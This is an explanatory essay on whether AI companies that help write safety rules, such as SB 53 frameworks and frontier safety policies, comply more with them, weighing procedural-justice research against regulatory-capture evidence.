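# Does taking part in writing safety rules make AI developers follow them?

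## What it means to take part in writing a safety rule, and to follow it

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems write or help write many of the safety rules that bind them. Some are internal policies, which a company drafts and publishes on its own. Others are codes that companies help governments draft. Defenders of this arrangement often say that people follow a rule more willingly when they helped make it. Critics answer that a company that helps make a rule will make it easy to follow. Both claims can be true, which is a large part of why the question is hard to settle.

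California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, requires every large developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A company that breaks the framework it wrote risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

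The reasoning behind SB 53 is that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and government bodies check the companies' claims about them. Eight days after that report came out, California published recommendations that lean the other way. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for everyone. The case for letting companies help write the rules is stronger if having a say makes them comply, and weaker if it mostly gets them softer rules.

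### Two kinds of rule

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 requires frameworks of this kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A typical policy sets a threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards that apply once a model reaches it. The policies differ a good deal. Nine of the twelve cover when or how often testing happens, and eight include conditions for halting development.

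A code of practice is a written set of commitments that companies may sign, and a company that signs is a signatory. The main example is the European Union's code for general-purpose AI models, which AI companies helped to draft.

It also matters who can change the text afterwards. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, but a signatory can't change a shared code on its own. Some companies revise their policies often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023.

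### Degrees of participation

Participation means any part that those bound by a rule have in making it, and the power it gives them varies widely. At the weak end, a company hears about a draft before it takes effect but has no chance to reply. This barely counts as participation, but it is a useful comparison. A company that comments on a draft can make its case, though the drafters can ignore it. A company that negotiates has more power, because the drafters want its agreement and will trade something for it. A vote gives each participant a share of the decision itself, but an engineer can vote against a rule, lose, and still have to follow it. Whoever writes the rule chooses its wording and what to leave out.

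The classic scale of participation is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, ranked eight levels by how much citizens could determine the final plan: manipulation, "therapy", informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She classed informing and consultation as tokenism because officials can listen to everyone and still do what they had planned. She also showed that participation can look more powerful than it is. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, residents decided almost nothing when officials asked them for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

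Arnstein's scale also applies to AI companies, but her sympathy for participants who want more power doesn't. She was writing about poor residents who faced city officials and took part in order to gain power. A large AI company already has power, and at the top of the scale it would control the rule that is supposed to restrain it.

### Voice, legitimacy and capture

Voice is the chance to state one's view before a decision, whether or not it changes the decision. It is one part of procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority makes decisions and treats people, as distinct from the outcomes they get. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide procedural justice into fair decision-making (voice and neutrality) and fair personal treatment (trust and respect). They also point out that fairness can apply both when a rule is made and when it is enforced.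 For example, officials can let the people affected by a proposed smoking ban discuss whether to have one, and they can enforce a ban even-handedly. Participation in writing a rule concerns the first stage, so a company could have a large say in a code and still face arbitrary enforcement, or have little say and be treated fairly by inspectors.

Legitimacy is the belief that an authority or rule is entitled to be obeyed. Because it is a belief, a rule can have or lack legitimacy regardless of how good the rule is. People who hold this belief comply because they feel they ought to, even without the threat of a fine.

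Regulatory capture is the shift of a rule or regulator away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broad definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. Read literally, that would include an engineer who corrects a mistake in a draft. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss use a stricter definition, reproduced in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, which requires that regulation move away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly" and through the industry's own intent and action. Carpenter concedes in ProMarket that the public interest is hard to define, and suggests the aims of statutes as one possible measure of it.

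The stricter definition of capture is more useful here, because it doesn't count every concession as capture. For example, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. That establishes a fall in stringency, meaning how much a rule demands and how much protection it gives if followed. Calling it capture would also require showing that the industry caused the change and that the public lost by it. Still, *Law Proofing the Future* names AI as a prime example of a sector prone to capture, because the technology moves fast, the companies know far more than the regulator, and a few of them hold most of the resources.

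### Three things people mean by "follow"

Suppose an AI laboratory requires staff to test the model for dangerous capabilities before each release. The laboratory could follow the rule as written by running the test the evening before launch, when nobody is willing to move the date. But this would defeat the rule's purpose, which is to find a danger while there is still time to act. If the laboratory instead gave the model to a few outside customers, tested it thoroughly over the next month, and only then released it widely, it would break the rule but might serve that purpose better. It could also produce an impressive test report after hardly any testing.

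Compliance means conduct that meets the rule, so the handsome report doesn't qualify. The evening test does, but only because the rule required too little. California's penalties make a similar distinction, treating failure to publish a required document and failure to comply with the framework as separate violations.

It is hard to check whether people or companies follow rules, partly because they may not report their own conduct truthfully. Tyler and Mentovich describe a survey in which Tyler asked 1,575 Chicago residents whether they had ever taken inexpensive items from shops without paying. All of them answered "never". Companies have at least as much reason to make themselves look good. Vague rules are also hard to check, because it is unclear what would count as breaking them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded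 twelve company frameworks and found commitments so vague that it was difficult to tell whether the companies had kept them.

A company that writes its own rule can also change the rule instead of breaking it, which most rule-followers cannot do. If a testing rule becomes inconvenient, for example, the company can publish a milder one and comply with that instead. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

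### The company and the people inside it

"AI developer" can mean a company or an engineer or researcher who works there. Research on fairness and obligation began with individuals, and a company has no sense of obligation of its own. Its executives and staff may feel one, but the company's incentives may override it. Malesky and Taussig, in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, argue that for firms, as for people, having a say increases legitimacy, which in turn increases compliance. That hypothesis needs evidence, and it is probably more plausible for a small factory whose owner makes every decision than for a company with thousands of employees.

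A company and its engineers can differ in whether they help write a safety rule and whether they follow it. A handful of policy staff may write a company's safety policy, while the engineers who have to run the tests first see it as a finished document. The company has then written the rule, but the engineers are at the bottom of Arnstein's ladder. At another company, the engineers might draft the testing rule themselves, and an executive might then waive it. California's law provides for cases where the interests of company and staff diverge. It protects "covered employees", those responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, when they report violations to the authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains.

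### Five routes from participation to compliance

Suppose many laboratories have a rule that requires testing before each release. In this invented example, laboratories that helped write their rule test before 90% of releases, while those that received their rule from outside test before 60%. There are at least five possible explanations for this difference, so it doesn't by itself show that helping to write a rule makes laboratories more likely to follow it.

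One explanation is legitimacy. The laboratories that helped draft the rule felt heard and came to see it as rightfully binding, so they now run the test even when a deadline is close and nobody would notice if they skipped it. This could happen even if their comments didn't change the rule's wording.

Taking part could also make developers more likely to follow a rule simply by giving them information, even if it doesn't change their attitude to the rule. Staff who took part in the drafting know which capabilities the test has to cover and how long it takes, while other laboratories find out in the week of the launch. Malesky and Taussig add that taking part may also teach a firm that the government is serious about enforcement. In that case, fear of a penalty would explain part of the apparent effect of having a say.

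Participants may also change the rule's text. Suppose the first draft required a ten-day test for every "release", even one that only corrected a typo in a menu. Engineers pointed this out, and the final rule applies only when the model itself has changed. That rule is easier to follow and no less protective. Now suppose the laboratories instead got the ten days cut to one afternoon. Compliance would rise then too, because the test is shorter, but the rule would be weaker. Malesky and Taussig call these the "better law" and "weaker law" versions of substantive change. Compliance rates alone can't distinguish them, so somebody has to measure stringency, for instance by planting a known dangerous capability in a trial model and seeing whether the test finds it.

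The last possible explanation is a selection effect, a difference that arises because those who join or choose a rule already differed from those who did not. Perhaps the laboratories that volunteered for the drafting were the ones that already tested nearly everything, and they would have reached 90 without an invitation.

Several of these can operate together, so each might account for part of the 30-point gap. The cleanest way to start separating their effects is to give every laboratory the same rule and let some of them comment on it, but keep the wording fixed whatever they say.

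| Route | Prediction with the text held fixed | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The gap remains | Brief every laboratory equally and ask only some for their views: the gap should survive |
| Information | The gap remains | Brief every laboratory equally: the gap should close |
| Better rule | No gap | Let the text change, then measure whether protection held up |
| Weaker rule | No gap | Let the text change, then measure whether protection fell |
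| Selection | The gap remains | Choose by lot which laboratories have a say: the gap should close |

Malesky and Taussig designed a field experiment in Vietnam, with firms assigned at random, to separate the effect of legitimacy from that of information. They acknowledge that such a design can't detect the effect of any changes participants secure in the rule. Those changes usually apply to every firm, so both groups respond alike and the comparison shows no difference. An experiment can therefore show that having a say has a real effect without showing whether the industry watered down the text.

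Each AI company writes its own safety policy, so some companies' rules are easier to follow than others. A company that promises ten days of testing and does eight has broken its rule, while one that promises to "consider appropriate testing" complies however little it tests.

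## The view that fair treatment and a say make people follow rules

Legitimacy is the most researched explanation of how participation might lead to compliance. Psychologists call the underlying idea procedural justice theory, and its best-known advocate is Tom Tyler, who ran the Chicago survey. His early work was about citizens, police and courts. Later researchers asked whether the theory also holds for employees, managers and regulated companies, and their studies come closest to the situation of AI developers.

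### The argument

The first premise is about how people judge those with power over them, such as a judge, an inspector or a boss. Tyler claims that when people decide whether an authority is fair, they give more weight to how it reached a result than to the result itself. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* (Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, 2018) lists six things that, according to Tyler, people look at: a chance to tell their side, consistent treatment, an unbiased official, a decision based on accurate information, a way to appeal, and respect.

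The second premise is that people who find the process fair come to see the authority as legitimate. The third is that people who see an authority as legitimate feel a duty to obey its rules, including those they dislike.

The fourth premise, the one that interests regulators, is that a sense of duty makes people follow rules even when nobody is watching, which fear of punishment mostly doesn't do. Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, calls following rules out of duty "voluntary deference". He distinguishes it from ordinary conformity by asking employees whether they follow rules even when nobody would know if they broke them.

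If all four premises hold, fairness is a cheap way to get rules followed. Tyler argues that companies that rely on cameras, drug tests and monitored email pay for the monitoring and then lose the goodwill of staff who feel distrusted. He also cites an estimate from his earlier work with Steven Blader that incentives account for about 10% of the variation in employees' behaviour. That low figure doesn't show that incentives are ineffective. If nearly everyone in a workplace faces the same incentives, those incentives can't explain much of the difference between employees, even if the incentives are effective.

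The premises also need separate evidence. A study showing that fair treatment makes an authority seem legitimate doesn't show that it makes people comply, since a driver can think the police are fair and still speed.

### From control to respect

The theory began with laboratory experiments on ways of settling disputes, which the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker reported in *Procedural Justice* (1975). They distinguished process control, which is control over the arguments and evidence the decision-maker hears, from decision control, which is control over the decision itself. They found that people would let a third party decide and still think the procedure fair, provided they kept control over presenting their own case.

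In the original theory of procedural justice, people want to present their case because it helps them get the result they deserve. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, describe this as a theory of control, to which later writers added the other aspects of fairness. Under the original theory, a company values the chance to comment on a draft rule because the comment might change the draft.

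Tyler extended the theory from settling disputes to obeying the law. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he used the Chicago survey and interviewed about half of the respondents again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those on speeding and parking, and what they thought of the police and courts. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler accounted for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Among those who had dealt with the police or courts, how fairly they were treated affected their view of the authorities more than whether they had won or lost.

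In this version, people no longer value fair treatment only because it gives them control over the outcome. A person who loses a case may still leave with more regard for the court if the hearing was respectful.

### Why being heard might matter when it changes nothing

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested the two explanations against each other in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 undergraduates a task for which the experimenter set a target. Some students could give their views before the experimenter fixed the target. Others could give theirs only after hearing the target, when it was too late to change anything. The rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who had no say.

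Thibaut and Walker's theory easily explains why speaking before a decision helps, but it has trouble explaining why it also helped students to speak when it was too late to change the decision. The researchers also asked students how much control they felt they had. Their answers accounted for some, but not all, of the effect of having a say on perceived fairness.

The usual explanation for the remainder is status. As Rorie and colleagues summarise it, people who get a hearing infer that the group values them, and people who feel valued are more inclined to do what the group expects. *Action or opportunity* reports an experiment with 100 undergraduates that fits this explanation. The opportunity to speak predicted how fair students thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. If the same holds for regulation, a company that had the chance to comment on a draft rule but didn't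 might think the final rule is as fair as a company that commented does.

Posch's doctoral thesis, which included several randomised experiments on people's views of the police, provides some evidence against the status explanation. Posch found that fair treatment had its effect through people's personal sense of power, not through their identification with a group. This finding is closer to Thibaut and Walker's explanation than to that of their successors.

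Either way, the students who spoke too late had no power over the target. Arnstein would have put them near the bottom of her ladder, and would probably have added that officials can use the effect cynically by holding a hearing after they have decided. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* similarly objects that police tactics still need moral and legal scrutiny even if fairness research finds that they help gain compliance. The students' task was also very different from following a safety rule. They judged the fairness of a target in a single laboratory session, and didn't have to follow an expensive rule for years while competitors ignored it.

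### What inspectors found in nursing homes

Nursing homes are a better test because inspectors record their violations, so researchers don't have to rely on managers' own accounts of how well they comply.

To explain why a manager's feelings would affect an organisation's conduct, Makkai and Braithwaite argue that a manager who resents a regulator can pass the resentment on through the organisation. They quote the head of an American nursing-home trade association, who said that when an owner thinks a fine is unfair, "he'll spite the bureaucrats by cutting the meat and eggs expenditure". A trade association has an interest in saying that fines backfire, so the remark is weak evidence, but it does describe how resentment could affect conduct. Makkai and Braithwaite also cite earlier work by Lind and others on companies in civil lawsuits, where the companies' representatives were more likely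 to accept an arbitrator's award, and skip the trial, if they thought the procedure was fair.

Their own study looked at a new inspection regime for Australian nursing homes. In 1987 the federal government moved to take over monitoring from the states and introduced 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. At least two inspectors, one of them a trained nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home and rated it on every standard. They then discussed the ratings with staff, and sometimes came back for more information when the home disputed one. Makkai and Braithwaite turned the ratings into a score from 0 to 31. Inspectors visited 410 homes and returned to 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later. The main analysis covered 192 homes, leaving out those that had changed director or had missing answers.

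They asked the directors of nursing about six aspects of fairness and tested whether homes whose directors answered more favourably had improved more between the two inspections.

| Facet | What it measured | Correlation with satisfaction | Predicted improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Inspectors let the director speak, took notice, and let it influence the ratings | 0.44 | Yes |
| Ethicality | Inspectors respected the director's rights | 0.46 | No |
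| Correctability | Complaints get a hearing and mistakes are easy to fix | 0.44 | No |
| Consistency | Inspectors rate different homes in the same way | 0.38 | No |
| Impartiality | Inspectors showed no bias over race, sex, age or the like | 0.27 | No |
| Accuracy | The director agreed with the first ratings | 0.08 | No |
| All except accuracy, combined | Overall fairness | 0.54 | No |

The study did not find the effect of overall fairness that the theory predicts, but it did not rule one out. A home whose director rated the inspectors one point higher on a ten-point fairness scale met 0.15 more standards at the second inspection, with a standard error of 0.20. This estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about a quarter of a standard per point to a gain of about half a standard. A gain of half a standard per point would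 matter a good deal over the whole scale.

Praise was more closely linked to improvement. Homes improved more when their inspectors reported giving credit and encouragement more often. One standard deviation more praise was associated with meeting about one and a half more standards.

The result for control seems to support giving companies a say, but it could be due to chance. With six facets tested, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time, if the facets were independent. In the theory's favour, Makkai and Braithwaite say that watching 58 inspections had led them to expect control to matter most. They also consider whether directors with more control talked the inspectors into better ratings, but think this unlikely because independent inspectors who rated the same homes agreed almost perfectly.

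The timing is also a problem, because the directors answered the questions about control after the second inspection. A director whose home had just done well might remember the inspectors as good listeners.

The control questions also combine voice and real influence, which need to be kept separate in the argument about participation. One question is about whether inspectors gave the director enough opportunity to speak, and another is about whether what the director said influenced the ratings. A high score could reflect either or both. Makkai and Braithwaite call for measures that separate the two.

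Amirkhanyan, Meier and O'Toole (2017), in *Managing in the Regulatory Thicket*, found a clearer link in the United States. They surveyed nursing-home administrators in 2013 and matched 717 responses, a quarter of those requested, to official inspection records. Their legitimacy scale combined three opinions: that the number of violations at the latest inspection was a fair measure of quality, that the inspectors had done a good job, and that the home's internal standards resembled the state's. A score about one standard deviation higher went with 0.65 fewer violations, about 11% of the average home's 5.87. The link held in for-profit and non-profit homes but not in public ones, possibly because public homes already build their work around government standards.

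The cause may run the other way. An administrator whose home has just received two violations will find it easier to call the inspectors fair than one whose home has just received twenty. Amirkhanyan and colleagues controlled for each home's violations at an earlier inspection, but that doesn't solve the problem. Their survey asked about the latest inspection, which for some homes will have been the one that supplied the violation count. The Australian data ease this concern somewhat, because directors' satisfaction with the regime had almost no correlation with their first compliance score and only a weak one (0.15) with their second. Managers' opinions therefore don't necessarily reflect their results.

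The American study also bears on whether participation improves compliance by informing people about the rules. Administrators who strongly agreed that they knew the standards very well ran homes with no fewer violations than the others, and in non-profit homes they may have done slightly worse. This is a weak test, because most administrators claimed to know the standards and nobody checked whether they did. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that knowing the rules is the main difference between good homes and bad ones.

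### What employees and managers say about themselves

Tyler and Blader's 2005 research on employees has much larger samples but softer measures. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*, their first study surveyed 540 employees of an American division of a multinational bank, and their second surveyed 4,430 employees across the country, along with 831 supervisors. In both studies, the researchers compared incentives and values as possible reasons for following rules. Incentives meant the chance that the company would notice and the resulting rewards or penalties. Values meant whether employees saw their company's authorities as legitimate and thought its values matched their own.

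Among the bank employees, values predicted rule-following better than incentives did. Blader and Tyler explain in an article for NYU Stern that in the national study, values again better predicted whether employees followed rules when unobserved and whether they deliberately broke them. However, incentives better predicted ordinary compliance, contrary to the researchers' prediction. This makes some sense if duty matters most where employees can't be monitored, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to replace monitoring with fairness.

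The measures can be criticised for overlapping. One of the statements that Tyler and Blader used to measure legitimacy was "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". They then asked the same people how often they neglected their supervisor's instructions, so the answers were likely to be related. Blader and Tyler recognised that self-reports were a weakness of the bank study, so they obtained the supervisors' ratings. They interpret the two studies together as showing that values generally matter more. But supervisors can only rate what they see, and the theory's most distinctive claim is about what employees do when their supervisors aren't looking.

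The evidence that fairness affects values is of the same kind. Tyler reports that whether employees see their company's rules as legitimate depends mainly on how fair the procedures at work are. He acknowledges that research on procedural justice hasn't always supported the theory, and cites a study of fisheries as an example.

Rorie and colleagues tested the theory on people closer to corporate safety decisions. They wrote to thousands of American professionals with environmental responsibilities at work, and 717 (about 12%) logged in to the survey. The researchers gave each respondent up to three invented scenarios and asked how likely they would be to act as the manager did. In some scenarios the manager broke the law by ignoring an agency's compliance order, ignoring the labelling rules for hazardous waste, or releasing far more of a toxic substance than the permit allowed. In others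 the manager went beyond the law by cutting emissions to 40% below the required level or adding security around toxic chemicals.

Views about fairness and legitimacy predicted very little. Respondents who thought people should obey even laws they disagree with were less willing to ignore the compliance order, but no less willing to break the other two rules. Those who thought regulators should let people defend themselves were more willing to add security, but no more willing to cut emissions. The effect on security was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation in how strongly they held this view. A supervisor's request had a more consistent effect, raising respondents' willingness to act in four of the five scenarios, including two of the three illegal ones.

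Rorie and colleagues noticed that ignoring an order and adding security both involve dealing directly with a government agency, while the other three actions don't. They concluded that fairness matters only when managers have direct contact with regulators. This is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. Across the five scenarios, they tested 38 relationships between these views and behaviour. Four were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. They also suggest that the security result could have another explanation, because a question about preventing terrorism may have stirred respondents' patriotism.

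Direct contact with regulators isn't enough by itself. In the American nursing homes, those whose administrators communicated more often with government agencies had lower quality ratings, probably because regulators spend more time on homes that are in trouble.

The larger limitation is that respondents said whether regulators *should* give people a chance to defend themselves, but nobody asked them whether a regulator had ever given them one. So the study shows that managers who value a hearing behave much like other managers, at least in imagined situations, but it provides little evidence on whether managers who get a hearing behave better.

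### Correlation and cause

The main objection to this literature is that most of it shows only correlation. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made this case in 2017, in an exchange with Tyler in the Annual Review of Law and Social Science. They accepted that people who think the police treat citizens fairly also tend to see the police as legitimate and to obey the law, but argued that no one had shown that fairer treatment would make people obey the law more.

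The correlation between perceived fairness and compliance could arise even if fair treatment did not make people follow rules. Someone who never breaks the law has few unpleasant encounters with the police, and so thinks well of them. Someone who grew up respecting authority may both trust inspectors and follow rules. Self-reported compliance adds to the problem, because a person who wants to look good will probably claim both to respect the authorities and to obey them.

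Nagin and Telep's point also matters in practice, because a government can order its inspectors to listen but can't dictate whether nursing directors feel heard. Evidence that feeling heard goes with compliance is useful to a regulator only if changing what inspectors do makes directors feel more heard, and if that in turn makes them comply more.

Tyler replied that experiments and other causal studies, many of them from outside policing, gave enough support to go ahead with reform. The early steps of the argument do have such support. Randomised experiments like the one by Lind and his colleagues show that having a say makes people judge a procedure as fairer, and Posch found causal evidence that fair treatment affects how legitimate the police seem. The step from legitimacy to compliance is harder to test, because researchers can't randomly assign a sense of duty.

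Nagin and Telep returned to the question a few years later in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, where they reviewed studies published since 2017. They still saw a lack of evidence that fairer treatment causes people to comply. But they found encouraging evidence that training in procedural justice changes police officers' attitudes, and that community policing with elements of procedural justice improves how citizens see the police.

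The four studies of regulated professionals are weaker on this point than the research on policing. None of them randomly assigned some managers or employees to fairer treatment. Makkai and Braithwaite's is probably the best, because it measured change over time and used inspectors' ratings. It found no clear effect of overall fairness on compliance. It's reasonable to believe that fair procedures make regulated people more content with a regime and more willing to call it legitimate. It's plausible that they also comply more as a result, but the evidence for this is patchy.

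### Where authorship comes in

Almost none of this evidence is about writing rules. The Australian directors said whether they had influenced their ratings, but nobody asked them whether they had influenced the 31 standards. The American administrators judged their inspectors. Tyler and Blader's employees judged the people in charge of their companies, regardless of who had drafted the rules. Helping to write rules might affect people in the same way as a fair hearing during an inspection, but that is an assumption.

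Makkai and Braithwaite mention Margaret Levi's theory of contingent consent, which holds that states secure compliance by striking a policy bargain that citizens see as just. This theory is more relevant to writing rules because it covers their content as well as their enforcement. But Levi was writing about whole societies, and a bargain between a government and a few large companies could seem just only to the companies.

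The theory fits even less well when a company writes a rule for itself. In procedural justice theory, people feel a duty to obey an authority because it listens to them and makes them feel respected. An AI company that drafts its own safety policy is both the authority and the party under it, so it's unclear who has listened to whom, or whom the company has a duty to obey. The theory applies more naturally to the company's engineers, who might follow the policy more willingly if their managers had asked for their views. But Tyler's analysis of workplaces assumes that leaders want their employees to follow the rules, and he expressly excludes companies whose leaders encourage rule-breaking for their own profit.

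Lind, Kanfer and Earley's result also complicates the case for having companies help write the rules. If people find a procedure fairer merely because someone listened to them, a regulator could get much of the benefit by hearing companies out early and then writing the rule itself. Writing the rule may add something more, such as pride in the result or embarrassment at breaking one's own word. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who chose a rule with people who were only consulted about it. Experiments that vary who chose the rule come closer to that comparison than any study of inspections can.

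## The view that firms use participation to weaken the rules

Companies have money at stake, unlike the students who gave their views on a target in the laboratory. They usually ask for a say in a rule because they want to change the wording, often to something cheaper to follow, and rarely just to feel heard. On this view, a company that helped write a rule may well follow it, but only because it made sure the rule would be easy to follow.

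### Stigler's argument

The best-known statement of this view is the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was disputing the idea that governments regulate only to serve the public by correcting market failures such as pollution. People now associate the article with "regulatory capture", although it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

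The argument is that companies have more reason to organise than the public does. A hypothetical rule might cost each of five companies $20 million and be worth $10 to each of 50 million people. The public would gain $500 million and the companies would lose $100 million, so the rule would be worth having. But each company could sensibly spend $1 million fighting it, while hardly anyone would read a 200-page draft to gain $10. ProMarket (2021) traces this logic to Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups find it easier to act together. Companies can also offer politicians campaign money and jobs after they leave office, which scattered consumers can't.

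Another problem with safety rules is that the people they protect usually never find out they were protected. A worker who would have lost a hand without a machine guard has no reason to write to the regulator about the guard.

Stigler was often thinking of firms that wanted more regulation because it kept competitors out. An AI company could do the same by supporting an expensive testing requirement that it already meets and a start-up can't afford. The main worry when AI companies help write safety rules, though, is that they will weaken the rules that bind them. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call this "corrosive capture".

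Stigler also claimed too much, which a fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket lists first among his article's weaknesses. American industries have not generally got the regulation they wanted. Coglianese's *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law* (2002) reports that the yearly cost of US environmental regulation, adjusted for inflation, rose from $33 billion in 1972 to $141 billion in 1992. Safety standards added at most about $200 to the cost of an average car before 1972, and nearly $900 by 1984. Those industries had lobbyists the whole time. The rules would probably have been even stricter without the lobbying, but that means only that industry has influence, which is a weaker claim than Stigler's.

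### Who knows the facts

Regulators often depend on the companies they regulate for basic facts. *How Do Firms Feel About Participation by Their Peers* (Malesky and Taussig 2019) describes an extreme case. The Vietnamese bureau that wrote safety rules for more than 60 million workers had seven full-time employees and three interns. The committee that drafted its rule on hazardous chemicals had no chemist. Its members downloaded other countries' rules, visited one large state-owned company and one large multinational, and turned most of the state-owned company's internal standards into the first draft.

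That company used only chemicals whose fires can be put out with water, so the draft required every firm to keep water-based extinguishers, even firms whose chemicals start fires that water can't put out. Several firms pointed this out, and the committee corrected the draft. This is a strong argument for consulting industry. But it also shows how one company's habits can end up in a national draft without any lobbying, if nobody on the committee knows enough to question them.

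A company can exploit its knowledge without lying, by answering the questions the regulator asks and keeping quiet about cheaper ways of reducing the risk. AI developers are in a similar position, since their staff know best how long a safety test takes and what happened when they ran it.

### Getting in early

When a US federal agency makes a rule, it normally publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone, and then issues a final version. Lawyers call this notice and comment. Companies can talk to the agency long before the proposal comes out, so the process is less open than it looks.

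Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, counted these early contacts for 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. For each rule, the agency logged an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, such as meetings, calls and letters, and another 86 written communications involving formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule and public interest groups averaged 0.7. The researchers chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting gifts, bribes and job offers, so an imbalance there is more likely to come from the process than from corruptible staff.

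These figures measure access, not influence. They count a plant manager's call about a smokestack the same as a lobbyist's call, and the EPA had to get data from plants because the law required it to base its limits on the best-performing plants in each industry.

Still, early access is valuable because a proposal is hard to change fundamentally once it is published. Courts may object if a final rule goes well beyond the proposal, so an agency that accepts a fundamental criticism may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again. Wagner and colleagues suggest that this disadvantages public interest groups, which are more likely to question the whole approach. Industry has often settled the approach with the agency beforehand, so it only needs to ask for small technical changes at the comment stage.

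Companies can also use early access to stop a rule. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2012) studied 19 rules at seven US transport agencies, using official documents and a telephone survey of 133 parties who had taken part before the agency published a proposal. She found that off-the-record conversations sometimes influenced what agencies proposed, even after she accounted for more open forms of participation. She also found suggestive evidence that they contributed to some rules being withdrawn. A study of compliance would miss this kind of influence, because no one has to comply with a withdrawn rule.

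Lobbyists get another chance near the end of rulemaking, when a White House office known as OIRA reviews important rules. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that industry supplied 65% of the participants in the office's meetings with outsiders, and public interest groups 12%. Rules discussed at a meeting were 29% more likely to change. The Center is an advocacy group. The 29% figure is also hard to interpret, because lobbyists probably ask for meetings about rules that were already likely to change.

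### Wording that is hard to break

A company that helps draft a rule can ask for wording that makes a breach hard to prove. For example, the first draft of the Vietnamese chemicals rule required trucks carrying flammable liquids to have a grounding wire, a "No Fire" sign and "suitable" fire-extinguishing equipment. After firms commented, the drafters kept only the requirement for suitable equipment. A driver can dispute whether an extinguisher is suitable more easily than whether a truck has a wire.

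Precise wording has a different weakness, which the socio-legal scholar Doreen McBarnet studied in tax and company law. She uses the term "creative compliance" for meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. She and Christopher Whelan analysed several such schemes, including one for hiding debt. British law required a company's group accounts to include its subsidiaries, which it defined by precise legal tests. Advisers therefore designed companies that the parent controlled in practice but that didn't meet the definition, and put the debt there. This let the parent obey the law while keeping investors from seeing what it owed.

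Similarly, an AI company could avoid a rule that requires safety tests for every "new model" by releasing a much more capable system as an update to an old one.

Helping to draft a rule may teach companies how to comply with it, but the people who took part also know best what each definition leaves out. Companies can use that knowledge for creative compliance, which means following a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Creative compliance raises compliance rates without making anyone safer.

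### How much comments change rules

Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) is the best-known evidence that business has more influence than other groups through public comments on proposed rules. It analysed more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and they had more influence on rules where they supplied a larger share of the comments.

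This is a correlation, and there are innocent explanations for it. Businesses may know more about the details and send better comments. Agencies also have a legal reason to take technical comments seriously, since a company can sue over a detail the agency ignored. So business could have more influence even if no official favoured it. That wouldn't help the public much if the rules still got weaker, but the remedy would be different.

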